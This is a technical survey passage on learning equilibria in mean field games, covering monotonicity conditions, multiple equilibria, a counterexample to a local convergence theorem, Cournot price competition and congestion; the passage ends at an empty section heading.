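In one or two dimensions $\varkappa$ has no upper limit. In $d\ge3$ dimensions it must be below $d/(d-2)$, which is 3 in three dimensions, 2 in four and 5/3 in five. A crowding cost of $m^2$ therefore qualifies in three dimensions but not in four. The linear cost $m$ grows too slowly for the first condition but meets the second. Since it is increasing, the uniqueness proof above still applies. The logarithmic cost from the towel example meets neither condition, because it tends to minus infinity where the beach is empty.

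These limits look too loose for costs that reward crowding. Suppose $\tilde f(m)=-m^{\varkappa}$ and the population concentrates in a region of width $\varepsilon$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the density grows like $\varepsilon^{-d}$, so the crowd part of the total cost falls like $-\varepsilon^{-d\varkappa}$, while the effort of holding the crowd together against noise grows only like $\varepsilon^{-2}$. If $d\varkappa>2$, which includes every $\varkappa>1$ in two dimensions, the total cost has no lower bound. The speed cap prevents this collapse in the algorithm, but the algorithm's limit may then be an equilibrium of the capped game only. Tang and Song's two-dimensional example, with cost $-1.5m^{4/5}$, avoids the problem because $d\varkappa=1.6$.

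Monotonicity can replace growth limits if the equilibrium need only hold in a weak sense. Alharbi and Gomes (2026), in *A Monotone Operator Approach to Separable Mean-Field Games with Mixed Boundary Conditions*, treat steady, noise-free flows of agents who enter through one part of a boundary and leave through another. They prove that weak solutions exist in any dimension when the local cost is strictly increasing in the density and grows like any positive power of it. They do not study how a population might learn such an equilibrium.

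### Displacement monotonicity

Monotonicity in the Lasry–Lions sense compares the costs of the same place under two crowds. Displacement monotonicity pairs each agent of one crowd with an agent of the other and compares the slopes of the cost where the two agents stand. Let $X$ and $X'$ be the positions of such a pair, drawn from $m$ and $m'$. For every way of pairing the crowds, the condition requires

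$$\mathbb E\big[\big(\nabla f[m](X)-\nabla f[m'](X')\big)\cdot(X-X')\big]\ge0.$$

If the cost does not depend on the crowd, this is convexity in position.

Displacement monotonicity holds in some games where agents prefer to be near each other. For example, suppose each agent's cost is half its average squared distance from the others. The slope of the cost at $x$ is then $x-a$, where $a$ is the mean position, and the expectation in the condition is the variance of $X-X'$, which is never negative. The Lasry–Lions integral for the same cost is $-|a-a'|^2$, where $a'$ is the mean of $X'$, so the coupling is not Lasry–Lions monotone. Conversely, a fixed private cost with two separate minima satisfies the Lasry–Lions condition because it does not depend on the other agents, but it is not displacement monotone because it is not convex.

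In the displacement game, the slope of the full cost $\tfrac12x^2+\theta xa$ is $x+\theta a$, and the condition becomes

$$\mathbb E|X-X'|^2+\theta\,(a-a')^2\ge0.$$

The mean of a square is at least the square of the mean, so this holds for every $\theta\ge-1$. The averaged loop converges for every $\theta>-1$. Displacement monotonicity covers that whole range here, while Lasry–Lions monotonicity covers only $\theta\ge0$.

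The main benefit of displacement monotonicity is uniqueness over any time horizon. *Quantitative convergence for displacement monotone Mean Field Games of control* (2025) proves that at most one equilibrium exists even when agents react to one another's actions as well as positions. *Quantitative convergence for displacement monotone mean field games with controlled volatility* (2023) proves existence and uniqueness when agents also choose how strongly noise affects them, provided that the final cost is strictly displacement monotone. For smooth displacement monotone costs, *A non-asymptotic approach to monotone stochastic differential games with many players* (2025) derives rates at which equilibria of the N-player game approach the mean field equilibrium, even when each player can respond to everyone's position.

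None of these results concerns smoothed policy iteration. However, Tang and Song's proof would still work if another argument for uniqueness replaced Lasry–Lions monotonicity, as long as the coupling has a potential. The company-seeking cost above has a potential because its kernel is even. But these results cannot yet be combined with Tang and Song's theorem, which is set in a periodic box, where every convex function is constant. Any displacement monotone game of interest needs a version of the theorem in unbounded space.

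### Weak monotonicity in finite games

In a finite game, the monotonicity condition can hold with equality for two different policies, and then several equilibria may exist. Aydın, Başar and Saldi (2026), in *Monotone Inclusion Approach to Weakly Monotone Discrete-Time Finite-Horizon Mean-Field Games*, call this case weak monotonicity. They require the inequality only for the sum over all periods, and only for distributions that some policy can generate. They assume that the crowd does not affect transitions and that rewards change at most in proportion to changes in the distribution. Their result does not require a potential, so it covers a rock-paper-scissors game.

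Under these assumptions the equilibria form a convex set when one describes each by its occupation flow, the share of agents in each state taking each action at each time. This rules out the isolated equilibria that appear in the game with two bars. The algorithm then works directly on occupation flows $\rho$. In terms of costs, write $c(\rho)$ for the list of costs that the crowd of $\rho$ produces. Round $k$ computes

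$$\rho^{k+1}=\Pi\big((1-\beta_k)\rho^k+\beta_k\rho^0-\alpha_k\,c(\rho^k)\big),$$

where $\Pi$ replaces its argument by the nearest flow that some policy can generate. The last term shifts agents away from expensive choices. On its own, such a step can circle an equilibrium, much as best responses do under the quarter-turn coupling. The term $\beta_k\rho^0$ pulls the flow back toward its starting point, with a weight that decreases like $1/k$, and this damps the rotation.

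Aydın and colleagues prove that the flow itself, not just its running average, converges to the equilibrium flow closest to $\rho^0$. *Last Iterate Convergence in Monotone Mean Field Games* had already proved convergence under weak monotonicity with a different algorithm, but without a rate. Each round of the anchored method requires the projection $\Pi$, a quadratic optimisation problem over all periods, states and actions, whereas a round of smoothed policy iteration needs only two sweeps through time. These results show that some algorithms can reach equilibrium in a monotone finite game even when the game has no potential. Whether smoothed policy iteration can do so remains open.

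### Near-potential games

Interactions in a real population are rarely exactly symmetric. Guo, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Limit Theory for N-Player α-Potential Games*, study N-player games that have a potential up to an error $\alpha$. The potential is a function $\Phi$ of everyone's policies such that, when one player changes policy, the change in that player's cost differs from the change in $\Phi$ by at most $\alpha$. If a set of policies comes within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum of $\Phi$, no deviation can lower $\Phi$ by more than $\varepsilon$. No player can then save more than $\alpha+\varepsilon$ by changing policy, so the policies form an approximate Nash equilibrium.

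They construct $\Phi$ by integrating each player's marginal costs along a straight line, and they bound $\alpha$ by the total asymmetry between one player and all the others. For an even kernel, the asymmetry is zero. For the sine kernel, each pair of players contributes at most $2\pi^2/N$, so the total stays near 20 however many players there are. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that, for smooth costs, the total asymmetry tends to zero as $N$ grows if and only if the limiting mean field game has a potential.

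They do not analyse learning algorithms, but the descent inequality for SPI1 suggests what would happen if the coupling were the sum of a part with a potential and a remainder of size $\delta$. In each round the greedy step lowers the total cost of the potential part by an amount proportional to $\zeta_na_n$, where $a_n$ is the squared gap between the greedy and the averaged policy. The remainder can raise it by at most a constant times $\delta\,\zeta_n\sqrt{a_n}$. So the total keeps falling until the gap $\sqrt{a_n}$ is of order $\delta$. After that the inequality no longer guarantees a decrease, and the averaged policy could keep moving near an equilibrium without settling.

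## What happens when there are several equilibria?

If a coupling has a potential but is not monotone, the game may have many equilibria. Every limit point of smoothed policy iteration is still an equilibrium, but the one the algorithm approaches depends on the starting policy and may not have the lowest total cost.

### Why a taste for company creates several equilibria

In the two-bar game of Magnino and colleagues, with bars at 2 and 4, an agent at $x$ pays

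$$c_1|a| + c_2\min(|x-2|,|x-4|) - \alpha\,m(x)$$

per period. If everyone is at one bar, each agent pays $-\alpha$. An agent who left for the other bar would pay 0 there, so nobody leaves. The same holds with the bars exchanged, which gives two equilibria.

Magnino and colleagues state that these are the only stationary equilibria when $\alpha$ is much larger than $c_2$ and $c_2$ much larger than $c_1$, but their formula allows others. Without noise, each agent in a crowd gathered $d$ steps from the nearer bar has a cost of $dc_2-\alpha$, while an agent who leaves has a cost of at least 0. The gathering is therefore an equilibrium whenever $\alpha\ge dc_2$. With their test values $\alpha=60$ and $c_2=15$, this holds at all seven positions. If the crowd gathers at the midpoint, each agent's cost is 15 higher per period than if it gathers at a bar, but no agent gains by moving alone.

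The midpoint can also remain an equilibrium when there is noise. Suppose noise pushes each agent one step left with probability 0.1 and one step right with probability 0.1. If all agents aim for the midpoint, 80 per cent of them end up there and 10 per cent at each bar. The cost is then −33 at the midpoint, −6 at the bars and at least 15 elsewhere, so aiming for the midpoint remains the best policy.

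### Stable solutions

To describe convergence near one equilibrium among several, Briani and Cardaliaguet (2016), in *Stable solutions in potential mean field game systems*, linearise the two equations of the game. Let $(u,m)$ be a solution, and let $v$ and $\rho$ be small changes in the value function and the distribution. Write $q=H_p(x,\nabla u)$ for the equilibrium policy and $f'[m]\rho$ for the first-order change in the crowd cost when the distribution changes by $\rho$. To first order, $(u+v,m+\rho)$ is also a solution with the same initial distribution if

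$$\partial_t v+\sigma\Delta v-q\cdot\nabla v+f'[m]\rho=0,$$

$$\partial_t\rho-\sigma\Delta\rho=\mathrm{div}\big(\rho\,q+m\,H_{pp}(x,\nabla u)\nabla v\big),$$

with $\rho=0$ at time 0 and $v=g'[m(T)]\rho(T)$ at time $T$, where $g'$ has the same meaning for the final cost. In the second equation, the term with $\nabla v$ describes how agents alter their movement when the slope of the value function changes. The solution $(u,m)$ is stable if these equations have only the zero solution.

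A stable solution $(u,m)$ is isolated, meaning that no other solution with the same initial distribution lies close to it. If a sequence of other such solutions converged to $(u,m)$, we could divide each one's difference from $(u,m)$ by its size to get rescaled differences of size 1. Because noise smooths the solutions, a subsequence of these would converge to a limit that also has size 1. That limit would be a nonzero solution of the linearised equations, which stability rules out.

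This definition of stability does not require a population pushed away from the equilibrium to return to it. In the displacement game, the equilibrium condition is $a=-\theta a$, and its linearised form has only the zero solution unless $\theta=-1$. The equilibrium at 0 therefore counts as stable for $\theta=-2$, even though the averaged loop moves away from it.

### The local convergence theorem

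Tang and Song state in their Theorem 3.10 that for every stable solution there is a $\delta>0$ such that SPI2 converges to that solution if the starting policy is within $\delta$ of the equilibrium policy at every time and place. They omit the proof for SPI1, which they describe as similar.

The proof subtracts the equilibrium from the current iterate. The difference solves the linearised equations with some extra error terms, and stability implies that it is at most a constant times those errors. Let $D_n$ be the largest difference between $\nabla u^{(n)}$ and $\nabla u$, and let $g_n$ be the largest gap between the greedy and the averaged policy. The estimate is

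$$D_{n+1}\le C\big(D_n^2+g_n\big)+\frac Cn .$$

The squared term comes from the linearisation and the last term from the change between rounds. Let $\eta$ satisfy $C\eta<1/4$, and let $N_0$ be a round after which $Cg_n$ and $C/n$ both stay below $\eta/4$. If $D_n\le\eta$ for some $n>N_0$, then $D_{n+1}<3\eta/4$, so the iterates stay within $\eta$ of the equilibrium from then on. Since $g_n$ tends to zero, so does $D_n$.

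The first $N_0$ rounds must also stay close to the equilibrium. Each of them may multiply the distance to it by some constant $K$, so Tang and Song require the starting policy to lie within $K^{-N_0}\eta$ of it. This radius can be extremely small, because the conditions on $\eta$ and $N_0$ imply $N_0>16C^2$. With $C=10$ and $K=2$, for example, $N_0$ exceeds 1,600 and the radius is below $10^{-480}$, far smaller than the smallest positive number in standard double-precision arithmetic, about $5\times10^{-324}$.

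### A gap in the proof

The proof also has a more serious problem with the order of its choices. The radius depends on $N_0$, the round after which the gap stays small in a given run, so it depends on the starting policy. The descent argument bounds $\sum a_n/n$ by the same constant for every start, but this does not limit how late the gap may become large. Briani and Cardaliaguet make their choices in the same order in their proof of the corresponding theorem for fictitious play.

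A game on a circle of length 1 shows that the problem is real. Agents pay $|q|^2/2$ for effort and have no final cost. Their crowd cost rewards company:

$$f[m](x)=-\theta\int\cos\big(2\pi(x-y)\big)\,m(y)\,dy .$$

The coupling is smooth and has a potential, so it meets the theorem's assumptions. If the population starts spread evenly, one equilibrium is for nobody to steer. Consider a ripple $r(t)\cos(2\pi x)$ in the distribution. The linearised equations reduce to

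$$r''=-\omega^2r,\qquad \omega^2=2\pi^2\theta-16\pi^4\sigma^2,$$

with $r(0)=0$ and $r'(T)+4\pi^2\sigma\,r(T)=0$. A nonzero ripple exists only if $\tan(\omega T)=-\omega/(4\pi^2\sigma)$, which happens for a discrete list of values of $\theta$. With $\sigma=0.1$ and $T=1$, the first two are about 1.12 and 2.24. For every $\theta$ not on the list, the even spread is a stable solution.

At $\theta=1.68$, the best response to an averaged distribution with a small ripple, whose time profile is the $\sin\omega t$ of the first critical value, produces a ripple 1.5 times as large, since $1.68/1.12=1.5$. The greedy update has the same effect to first order, because near an equilibrium the value function of the current policy differs from that of the best response only to second order. With the weights $2/(n+2)$, the ripple after $n$ rounds is $(n+2)/2$ times its initial size, and it keeps growing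 until it is too large for this calculation to apply. Starting ten times closer to the equilibrium only delays the departure about tenfold, so no single $N_0$ works for all nearby starting policies.

The even spread is thus a stable solution, but the algorithm moves away from it when started nearby, so Theorem 3.10 does not hold as stated. The theorem for fictitious play fails in the same example.

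The conclusion holds if the stable solution is also a local minimum of the total cost. Stability isolates the minimum, and the uniform bounds on the iterates then imply that the total cost near the edge of a small neighbourhood exceeds the minimum by at least some $h>0$. After round $N$, the errors $C/n^2$ in the descent inequality can raise the total cost by at most $C/N$ altogether. We can choose $N$, independently of the starting policy, so that $C/N<h/2$ and later steps are too small to skip the region near the edge. If the starting policy is close enough to the solution, the iterate after $N$ rounds is still inside the neighbourhood, with a total cost less than $h/2$ above the minimum. Later iterates then stay in the neighbourhood, where the original solution is the only equilibrium.

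Briani and Cardaliaguet show that solutions of this kind are common. If an equilibrium minimises the total cost from time 0, then its continuation from any later time $t_1$ is a stable solution of the game starting at $t_1$, and the only minimiser of that game. The circle example shows why $t_1$ must be later than 0. For $\theta=1.68$ and a crowd that starts evenly spread, the total cost is lowest when the crowd gathers around some point. By symmetry this can be any point on the circle, so the minimising equilibria form a continuous family and none is isolated. Once the crowd has begun to gather around one point, only one minimiser remains.

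### Tang and Song's two-dimensional test

Tang and Song ran one experiment in which agents prefer crowded places. The crowd cost is $-1.5\,m^{4/5}$, which falls as the density $m$ at the agent's location rises. Agents move in the unit square with reflecting edges, and the private cost $5(\cos2\pi x_1+\cos2\pi x_2)$ is lowest at the centre. The population starts in two strips along $x_1=0.2$ and $x_2=0.2$, and the final cost is lowest at $(0.8,0.8)$. The experiment uses $\sigma=0.25$, $T=0.5$ and a grid spacing of 0.01 in time and in each space direction.

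In the computed solution, the crowd moves quickly to a nearly steady pattern, keeps it for most of the period and leaves it only near the final time, a behaviour called a turnpike. The test shows that the algorithm can produce a plausible solution without monotonicity. It does not test local convergence, because Tang and Song report only one run, from one starting policy. It is also unclear whether this game has several equilibria. The private cost differs by 20 between the centre and the corners, while a density of 5 lowers the crowd cost by only about 5.4, so the pull of the centre may dominate. Theorem 3.10 would not cover the game in any case, because it assumes a nonlocal coupling.

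### Which equilibrium the algorithm reaches

A small change to the displacement game shows how the starting point determines the outcome. Let an agent's cost be $\tfrac12x^2-2xa+x$, where $x$ is its displacement, limited to between −5 and 5, and $a$ is the mean displacement. The last term gives negative displacements a slightly lower cost. The best response to $a$ is $2a-1$, cut off at the limits, so the equilibria are −5, 1 and 5.

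| Equilibrium | Total cost | Starting means that lead to it |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | −17.5 | below 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | exactly 1 |
| 5 | −7.5 | above 1 |

Both end points are local minima of the total cost, and the averaged loop converges to either one when it starts nearby. From a starting mean of 2 it goes to 5, although every agent's cost would be 10 lower at −5. The loop uses only the current average, so it doesn't compare distant equilibria.

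Symmetry can also keep the algorithm at an equilibrium that does not minimise the total cost. Briani and Cardaliaguet consider games that are unchanged by a reflection, but in which some asymmetric distribution has a lower crowd potential than every symmetric one. They prove that if the horizon is long and the coupling strong, such a game has both a symmetric equilibrium and an asymmetric minimiser of the total cost. The steps of smoothed policy iteration preserve symmetry, so a run whose initial distribution and starting policy are symmetric can approach only symmetric equilibria, though in practice rounding errors may break the symmetry. Starting from several asymmetric policies and comparing the total costs of the results is a simple safeguard, but it doesn't guarantee finding the lowest.

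### Selection by common noise

Another approach is to change the game slightly so that only one equilibrium remains. Common noise consists of random shocks that move all agents together, unlike the separate jostling of each agent. Delarue and Vasileiadis (2021), in *Exploration noise for learning linear-quadratic mean field games*, use the model

$$dX_t=\alpha_t\,dt+\sigma\,dB_t+\varepsilon\,dW_t,$$

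where $\alpha_t$ is the control, $B$ is the agent's own noise and $W$ is common to everyone. Costs are quadratic in the agent's position and control, and the population matters only through its mean. Without common noise the game can have many equilibria. For any $\varepsilon>0$ it has exactly one, even if the coupling is not monotone. Common shocks can carry the mean anywhere, so an equilibrium must specify behaviour for every value of the mean. This behaviour solves a diffusion equation with a unique smooth solution.

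Delarue and Vasileiadis also modify fictitious play. In each round, agents compute a best response as if the previous round's policy had shifted the common noise. The modified algorithm converges without requiring a potential or monotonicity, which they could not prove for ordinary fictitious play, even with common noise. In their two-dimensional simulations, ordinary fictitious play without common noise could fail to converge. In a one-dimensional game with several equilibria, the modified algorithm with weak noise reached the equilibrium that theory predicts, whereas the ordinary one converged, but not always to that equilibrium.

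The noise has a price, since the result is only an approximate equilibrium of the original game. After $n$ rounds with $p$ time steps, an agent can gain at most an amount of order

$$\varepsilon+\frac1\varepsilon\left(\frac1n+\sqrt{\frac{1+\ln p}{p}}\right),$$

up to a logarithmic factor. If the time steps are fine enough to ignore the last term, the best noise strength is about $n^{-1/2}$ and the possible gain is of the same order. The analysis does not identify the equilibrium that remains as $\varepsilon$ tends to zero, and it does not cover smoothed policy iteration.

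Cecchin and Delarue (2020), in *Selection by vanishing common noise for potential finite state mean field games*, prove that for finite-state games with a potential, vanishing common noise rules out equilibria that do not minimise the total cost. The same rule would leave only −5 in the table above. Delarue and Foguen Tchuendom (2018), in *Selection of equilibria in a linear quadratic mean-field game*, study a class of games in which vanishing noise selects the same equilibria as the limit of games with $N$ players. Choosing the equilibrium with the lowest cost for each agent gives a different answer. The answers can differ because the total cost is generally not the agents' average cost.

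### When play does not settle

Without a potential, the algorithm may never approach an equilibrium. The history of play can still satisfy a weaker condition, called coarse correlated equilibrium. Muller, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Equilibria in Mean-Field Games*, define it with a mediator who first draws a mixture of policies $\nu$ for the whole population at random and then recommends to each agent a policy $q$ drawn from $\nu$. Agents know how the mediator draws but must decide whether to obey before they hear the recommendation. In terms of costs, the condition is

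$$\mathbb E\big[J(q;m^\nu)\big]\le\mathbb E\big[J(q';m^\nu)\big]\quad\text{for every fixed policy }q',$$

where $m^\nu$ is the distribution that the mixture generates. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the mediator always draws the same mixture. A correlated equilibrium is more demanding than a coarse one, because agents must still want to obey after hearing their recommendation.

The planar game in which the averaged mean circles the equilibrium shows how much weaker the coarse correlated condition is than the Nash condition. An agent who knows the current mean can always lower its cost by 0.75 by deviating, so no round is close to a Nash equilibrium. Now suppose a mediator picks a past round uniformly at random and tells everyone to play that round's average. Agents who obey have an average cost of −0.75. An agent who refuses must commit to one displacement without knowing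 which direction the mean points, and the best such choice has an average cost of about −0.4. Nobody gains by refusing, so the history is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

Not every history satisfies the condition. Muller and colleagues obtain one that does with no-regret algorithms, whose average cost over $K$ rounds exceeds that of the best fixed policy in hindsight by at most order $1/\sqrt K$. They run such an algorithm on a small set of policies, add to the set a best response to the resulting history, and repeat until the best response is already in the set. The procedure must stop because a finite game has finitely many deterministic policies. It does not require a potential or monotonicity, but agents can use the result only if they share a source of randomness, such as a mediator or a public signal.

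## What if agents affect one another through prices, speeds or transition probabilities?

Tang and Song's theorem covers games in which the crowd adds a cost $f[m](x)$ to an agent's private cost $L(x,q)$, where the added cost depends on where agents are but not on what they do. Many populations interact in other ways. Firms affect one another through a market price that depends on how much each sells, walkers need more effort to keep up their speed in a dense crowd, and the risk of infection depends on how many people are ill. Smoothed policy iteration has a complete convergence theorem for a model of price competition. For crowds that slow movement, the available theorem covers plain policy iteration over short horizons. When the crowd changes the transition probabilities, even the usual monotonicity condition is no longer informative.

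### Firms that share a price

*Learning equilibria in Cournot mean field games of controls* studies a model of many firms that each own a limited stock of a resource such as oil. Economists call competition through quantities Cournot competition, and a mean field game of controls is one in which agents react to one another's actions as well as positions. A firm with stock $X$ sells at a rate $q\ge0$, and its stock follows

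$$dX_t=-q_t\,dt+\sqrt{2\sigma^2(X_t)}\,dB_t .$$

The stock cannot exceed a maximum $L$, and a firm whose stock reaches zero leaves the market. It is simplest to state this game in profits, which are negative costs. A firm earns $qP(t)-\gamma q-\kappa q^2$ per unit of time, discounted at rate $\lambda$, and takes the price $P(t)$ as given. The price is a decreasing function of total output:

$$P(t)=P\big(t,\psi(t)\big),\qquad \psi(t)=\int_0^L q(t,x)\,m(t,x)\,dx .$$

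One example is the linear price $\pi-\psi e^{-\rho t}/E$, where $\pi$ is the price of a substitute, $E$ measures buyers' wealth and $\rho$ is the growth rate of demand.

Let $u$ be a firm's expected remaining profit. Its derivative $\partial_xu$ is the value of one more unit left in stock, which economists call the Hotelling rent. A firm sells until the price, less this rent, equals the marginal cost $\gamma+2\kappa q$. If even the first unit is not worth selling, it sells nothing. Total output must therefore satisfy

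$$\psi(t)=\int_0^L\max\left(0,\frac{P(t,\psi(t))-\gamma-\partial_xu(t,x)}{2\kappa}\right)m(t,x)\,dx$$

at every time. This fixed-point equation is additional to the two equations of an ordinary mean field game. For given $u$ and $m$ it has exactly one solution, because the left side rises with $\psi$ and the right side does not.

The algorithm never solves the extra equation. It fixes the price at the level that the averaged policy produces, so the equation holds only in the limit. Otherwise a round is the same as in SPI1. After solving the forward equation for the distribution $m^{(n)}$ that the averaged policy $\bar q^{(n)}$ generates, the algorithm updates the price,

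$$P^{(n)}(t)=P\Big(t,\int_0^L\bar q^{(n)}m^{(n)}\,dx\Big),$$

and evaluates $\bar q^{(n)}$ at this price, which gives $u^{(n)}$. The greedy update sets the new rate to $(P^{(n)}-\gamma-\partial_xu^{(n)})/2\kappa$, cut off below at 0 and above at $C_P/2\kappa$. The new policy enters the average with the weight $\beta/(n+\beta)$.

The constant $C_P$ bounds how far the price can exceed $\gamma$. For a price with constant elasticity, $P=E^{1/\eta}e^{\rho t/\eta}(\delta+\psi)^{-1/\eta}$, the Cournot paper gives $C_P=(E/\delta)^{1/\eta}-\gamma$. If demand grows, this bound is right only at time 0, and the first term needs the factor $e^{\rho T/\eta}$ for the bound to hold up to time $T$.

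### One equilibrium, however strong the competition

The theorem assumes a smooth decreasing price, noise that never vanishes, and an initial density that is positive except at zero stock. Under these assumptions, the game has exactly one equilibrium, and the algorithm converges to it from any smooth starting policy that stays within the cap. The theorem doesn't require weak competition or a short horizon.

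The uniqueness proof compares two supposed equilibria, as in the ordinary game. With the same cross-multiplication and integration by parts, it arrives at

$$\int_0^T e^{-\lambda t}\Big[\kappa\,\Delta(t)-\big(P_1-P_2\big)\big(\psi_1-\psi_2\big)\Big]dt\le0,$$

where $\Delta(t)$ is the squared difference between the two policies, added up over both populations. $\Delta$ cannot be negative, and the product cannot be positive, because the price is lower whenever output is higher. Both are therefore zero, so the two price paths coincide, and with them the value functions and policies.

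Convergence also needs a potential, which exists here because the price depends on a single number and so has an antiderivative $\Phi(t,\psi)$, the area under the demand curve. Subtracting production costs from $\Phi$ gives the total surplus of buyers and firms. The descent argument for potential games then applies, with surplus (up to a term for the final value of the remaining stock) rising instead of total cost falling.

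Earlier results on related models usually assumed that competition, measured by $1/E$, or the horizon was small. Those results are not exactly comparable, because in the nonlinear versions of those models a firm's price depends on a combination of its own output and everyone else's, whereas here it depends only on total output. The two families of models agree when the price is linear, $\rho=\gamma=0$ and $\kappa=1$.

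The Cournot paper tests the algorithm on two markets. The first has stocks up to 6, a horizon of 15 and a grid of 300 by 2,000 points, and is run once with constant noise and once with noise proportional to the stock. Proportional noise violates the theorem's assumptions because it vanishes at zero stock. The second is an oil market from earlier work by Guéant, Lasry and Lions, with stocks up to 60, a horizon of 150 and proportional noise. The exploitability and the weighted gap between the greedy and averaged policies fell in all the runs. In the oil market, the computed price and output matched the earlier results, with output rising and then falling in a pattern called a Hubbert peak.

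In the oil market, demand grows by 2 per cent per unit of time, and correcting $C_P$ for this growth raises the cap from about 1.4 to about 18. The lower cap is probably harmless, because a firm with a stock of 30 can sell only 0.2 per unit of time on average over the horizon.

### A one-period market

Without exhaustion, the equilibrium can be calculated directly. Suppose the price is $10-3a$ at mean output $a$, and producing $q$ costs $2q+q^2/2$. The most profitable output is $8-3a$, or zero if that is negative. Setting this equal to $a$ gives an equilibrium output of 2 and a price of 4. The total surplus is $8a-2a^2$ when every firm produces $a$.

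If all firms start at 0 and repeatedly adopt the best reply, output alternates between 8 and 0 forever. The table shows the smoothed version with $\beta=2$.

| Round | Mean output | Price | Best reply | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | −14 | 0 | −64 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 2 | 0 | 7.11 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 6 | 4 | 7.11 |
| 4 | 2.40 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 7.68 |
| 5 | 1.87 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 7.96 |
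| 6 | 2.02 | 3.94 | 1.94 | 8.00 |

Near the equilibrium, this is the displacement game with $\theta=3$, where $\theta$ is the steepness of the price divided by $2\kappa$, and $2\kappa=1$ here. The plain loop therefore overshoots. Smoothing fixes this, though agents still flood the market in the first round.

### Learning from observed actions

Meynard proves that the algorithm described earlier, in which agents compute full best responses and average the actions they observe, converges for a broad class of games of controls. The cost $L(t,x,\alpha,m)$ may depend on the joint distribution $m$ of positions and actions, provided it derives from a potential, is bounded below, and has slopes that change at most in proportion to changes in $m$. It must also be convex in position and action together, and strongly convex in the action. Agents move in unbounded space, and the theorem allows common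 noise.

Common noise makes the distribution random, so convergent subsequences are harder to extract. The limit is therefore an equilibrium in a weak sense, a probability law over crowd paths under which no agent gains on average by deviating. If the potential is also convex along averages of positions and actions, the equilibrium is unique and the actions themselves converge to it. Then the distance to equilibrium is at most a constant times the gap between the best response and the averaged action, so the gap is a reliable stopping test. The theorem doesn't cover firms that leave the market when their stock runs out.

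Meynard also studies a planner who controls everyone and minimises the total cost $\mathcal J$ by gradient descent, $\alpha^{n+1}=\alpha^n-\eta_n\nabla\mathcal J(\alpha^n)$. When positions follow $dX=-\alpha\,dt+\sigma\,dW$, the gradient at time $t$ is

$$\nabla\mathcal J(\alpha)_t=\partial_\alpha L-U_t,\qquad U_t=\mathbb E\Big[\nabla_xG+\int_t^T\nabla_xL\,ds\;\Big|\;\text{information at }t\Big],$$

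where $G$ is the final cost. This is the marginal cost of acting now, less the later saving that the movement brings, for one agent who takes the crowd as given. A zero gradient is thus an agent's own first-order condition. With individual noise, that condition has only one solution for a fixed crowd, which must be the best response. Every limit point of the descent is therefore an equilibrium, even without convexity in position, if the steps $\eta_n$ have an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares.

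If effort costs $|\alpha|^2/2$, then $\partial_\alpha L=\alpha$ and the descent step becomes

$$\alpha^{n+1}=(1-\eta_n)\,\alpha^n+\eta_n\,U^n .$$

This has the same form as SPI1's averaging step, with $U^n$ in place of the greedy policy. But $U^n$ holds the agent's later actions fixed, whereas the slope of the value function lets the policy respond to the new position.

The limit need not be the planner's optimum, since the descent uses only local information. The objective $\mathcal J$ is also not the agents' average cost. In the one-period market, descent on negative surplus leads each firm to an output of 2 and a profit of 2. A cartel maximising the firms' joint profit would have each firm produce $8/7\approx1.14$ and earn 4.57.

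### When a crowd slows its members

Yu, Du and Tang (2026), in *Beyond separability*, call a Hamiltonian separable if it has the form $H_0(x,p)-f(x,m)$, so that the crowd contributes a term unrelated to movement. Congestion breaks this form. In a test problem of Laurière and colleagues, from their 2021 work on policy iteration, moving at speed $q$ through density $m$ costs

$$\tfrac12(1+4m)^b\,|q|^2+\zeta m .$$

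The optimal velocity is $\nabla u/(1+4m)^b$, so people react less to the same incentive where the crowd is thick.

Such a cost generally has no potential. With $b=1$, extra density raises an agent's cost at the rate $2|q|^2$, which is 8 for a runner at speed 2 and 2 for a walker at speed 1. The walker imposes more cost on the runner than the runner imposes on the walker. If a third agent stands elsewhere and affects neither, the two sides of the three-state test for a potential are 8 and 2, so the test fails. The proof for smoothed policy iteration relies on a total cost that does not exist here.

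The contraction theorem of Laurière and colleagues for plain policy iteration does without a potential. It requires the following:

- For positive densities, the Hamiltonian and its derivatives $H_p$, $H_{pp}$ and $H_{mp}$ change at a locally bounded rate, and the Hamiltonian is strictly convex in $p$.
- The final cost has bounded second derivatives and does not depend on the crowd.
- The initial density is smooth and has a positive lower bound.
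- The horizon is short enough and the speed cap large enough.

The lower bound matters because some congestion costs, such as $\sqrt m\,|q|^2/2$, are zero where nobody is present, so the optimal speed there is unlimited. Over a short horizon the density cannot fall far below its starting values, so it stays away from zero.

Because the best action now depends directly on the density, the policy is out of date as soon as the density changes. A second version of the algorithm therefore updates the policy twice per round, before and after evaluating it. In a two-dimensional test with the cost $\sqrt m\,|q|^2/2$, the second version needed 29 rounds to reduce the change in density to $10^{-8}$, compared with 37 for the first. Its first ten rounds took 19 seconds, while ten rounds of an iteration that solves the full control problem took 34 seconds.

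In the test with cost $\tfrac12(1+4m)^b|q|^2+\zeta m$, agents start in the middle of a circle and head for the nearer of two targets. The table gives the longest horizon at which the first version converged.

| Crowd aversion $\zeta$ | $b=1.5$ | $b=1.2$ | $b=1.0$ | $b=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | over 50 | under 3.4 | under 1.6 | under 1.1 |
| 0.6 | over 50 | over 50 | under 3.0 | under 1.5 |
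| 0.4 | over 50 | over 50 | over 50 | under 4.2 |
| 0.2 | over 50 | over 50 | over 50 | over 50 |

Stronger crowd aversion shortens the horizon. Stronger congestion lengthens it, presumably because slower agents overshoot less.

Multiple equilibria cannot explain the failures. The uniqueness proof for ordinary games extends to a Hamiltonian $H(m,p)$ if

$$-4\,H_m\,H_{pp}\ge m\,|H_{mp}|^2 .$$

For the congestion part of this cost, the condition reduces to $1+4m\ge2bm$, which holds at every density when $b\le2$. The term $\zeta m$ makes the condition easier to satisfy. Every game in the table therefore has at most one equilibrium at any horizon. The iteration more likely fails because of the overshoot that smoothing was designed to correct, so smoothing may well work here, but no published theorem proves it.

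Yu and colleagues address another limitation, the need for noise, by comparing a game without noise to the same game with a little added. They allow non-separable Hamiltonians. If the added noise term in each agent's movement is $\varepsilon\,dB$, the value function changes on any bounded region by at most a constant times $\varepsilon$. One could therefore solve the noisy game and use its value function to approximate that of the noiseless game. They assume that the Hamiltonian varies smoothly with the whole distribution, which excludes costs that depend on the density at a single point.

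### When the crowd changes the transition probabilities

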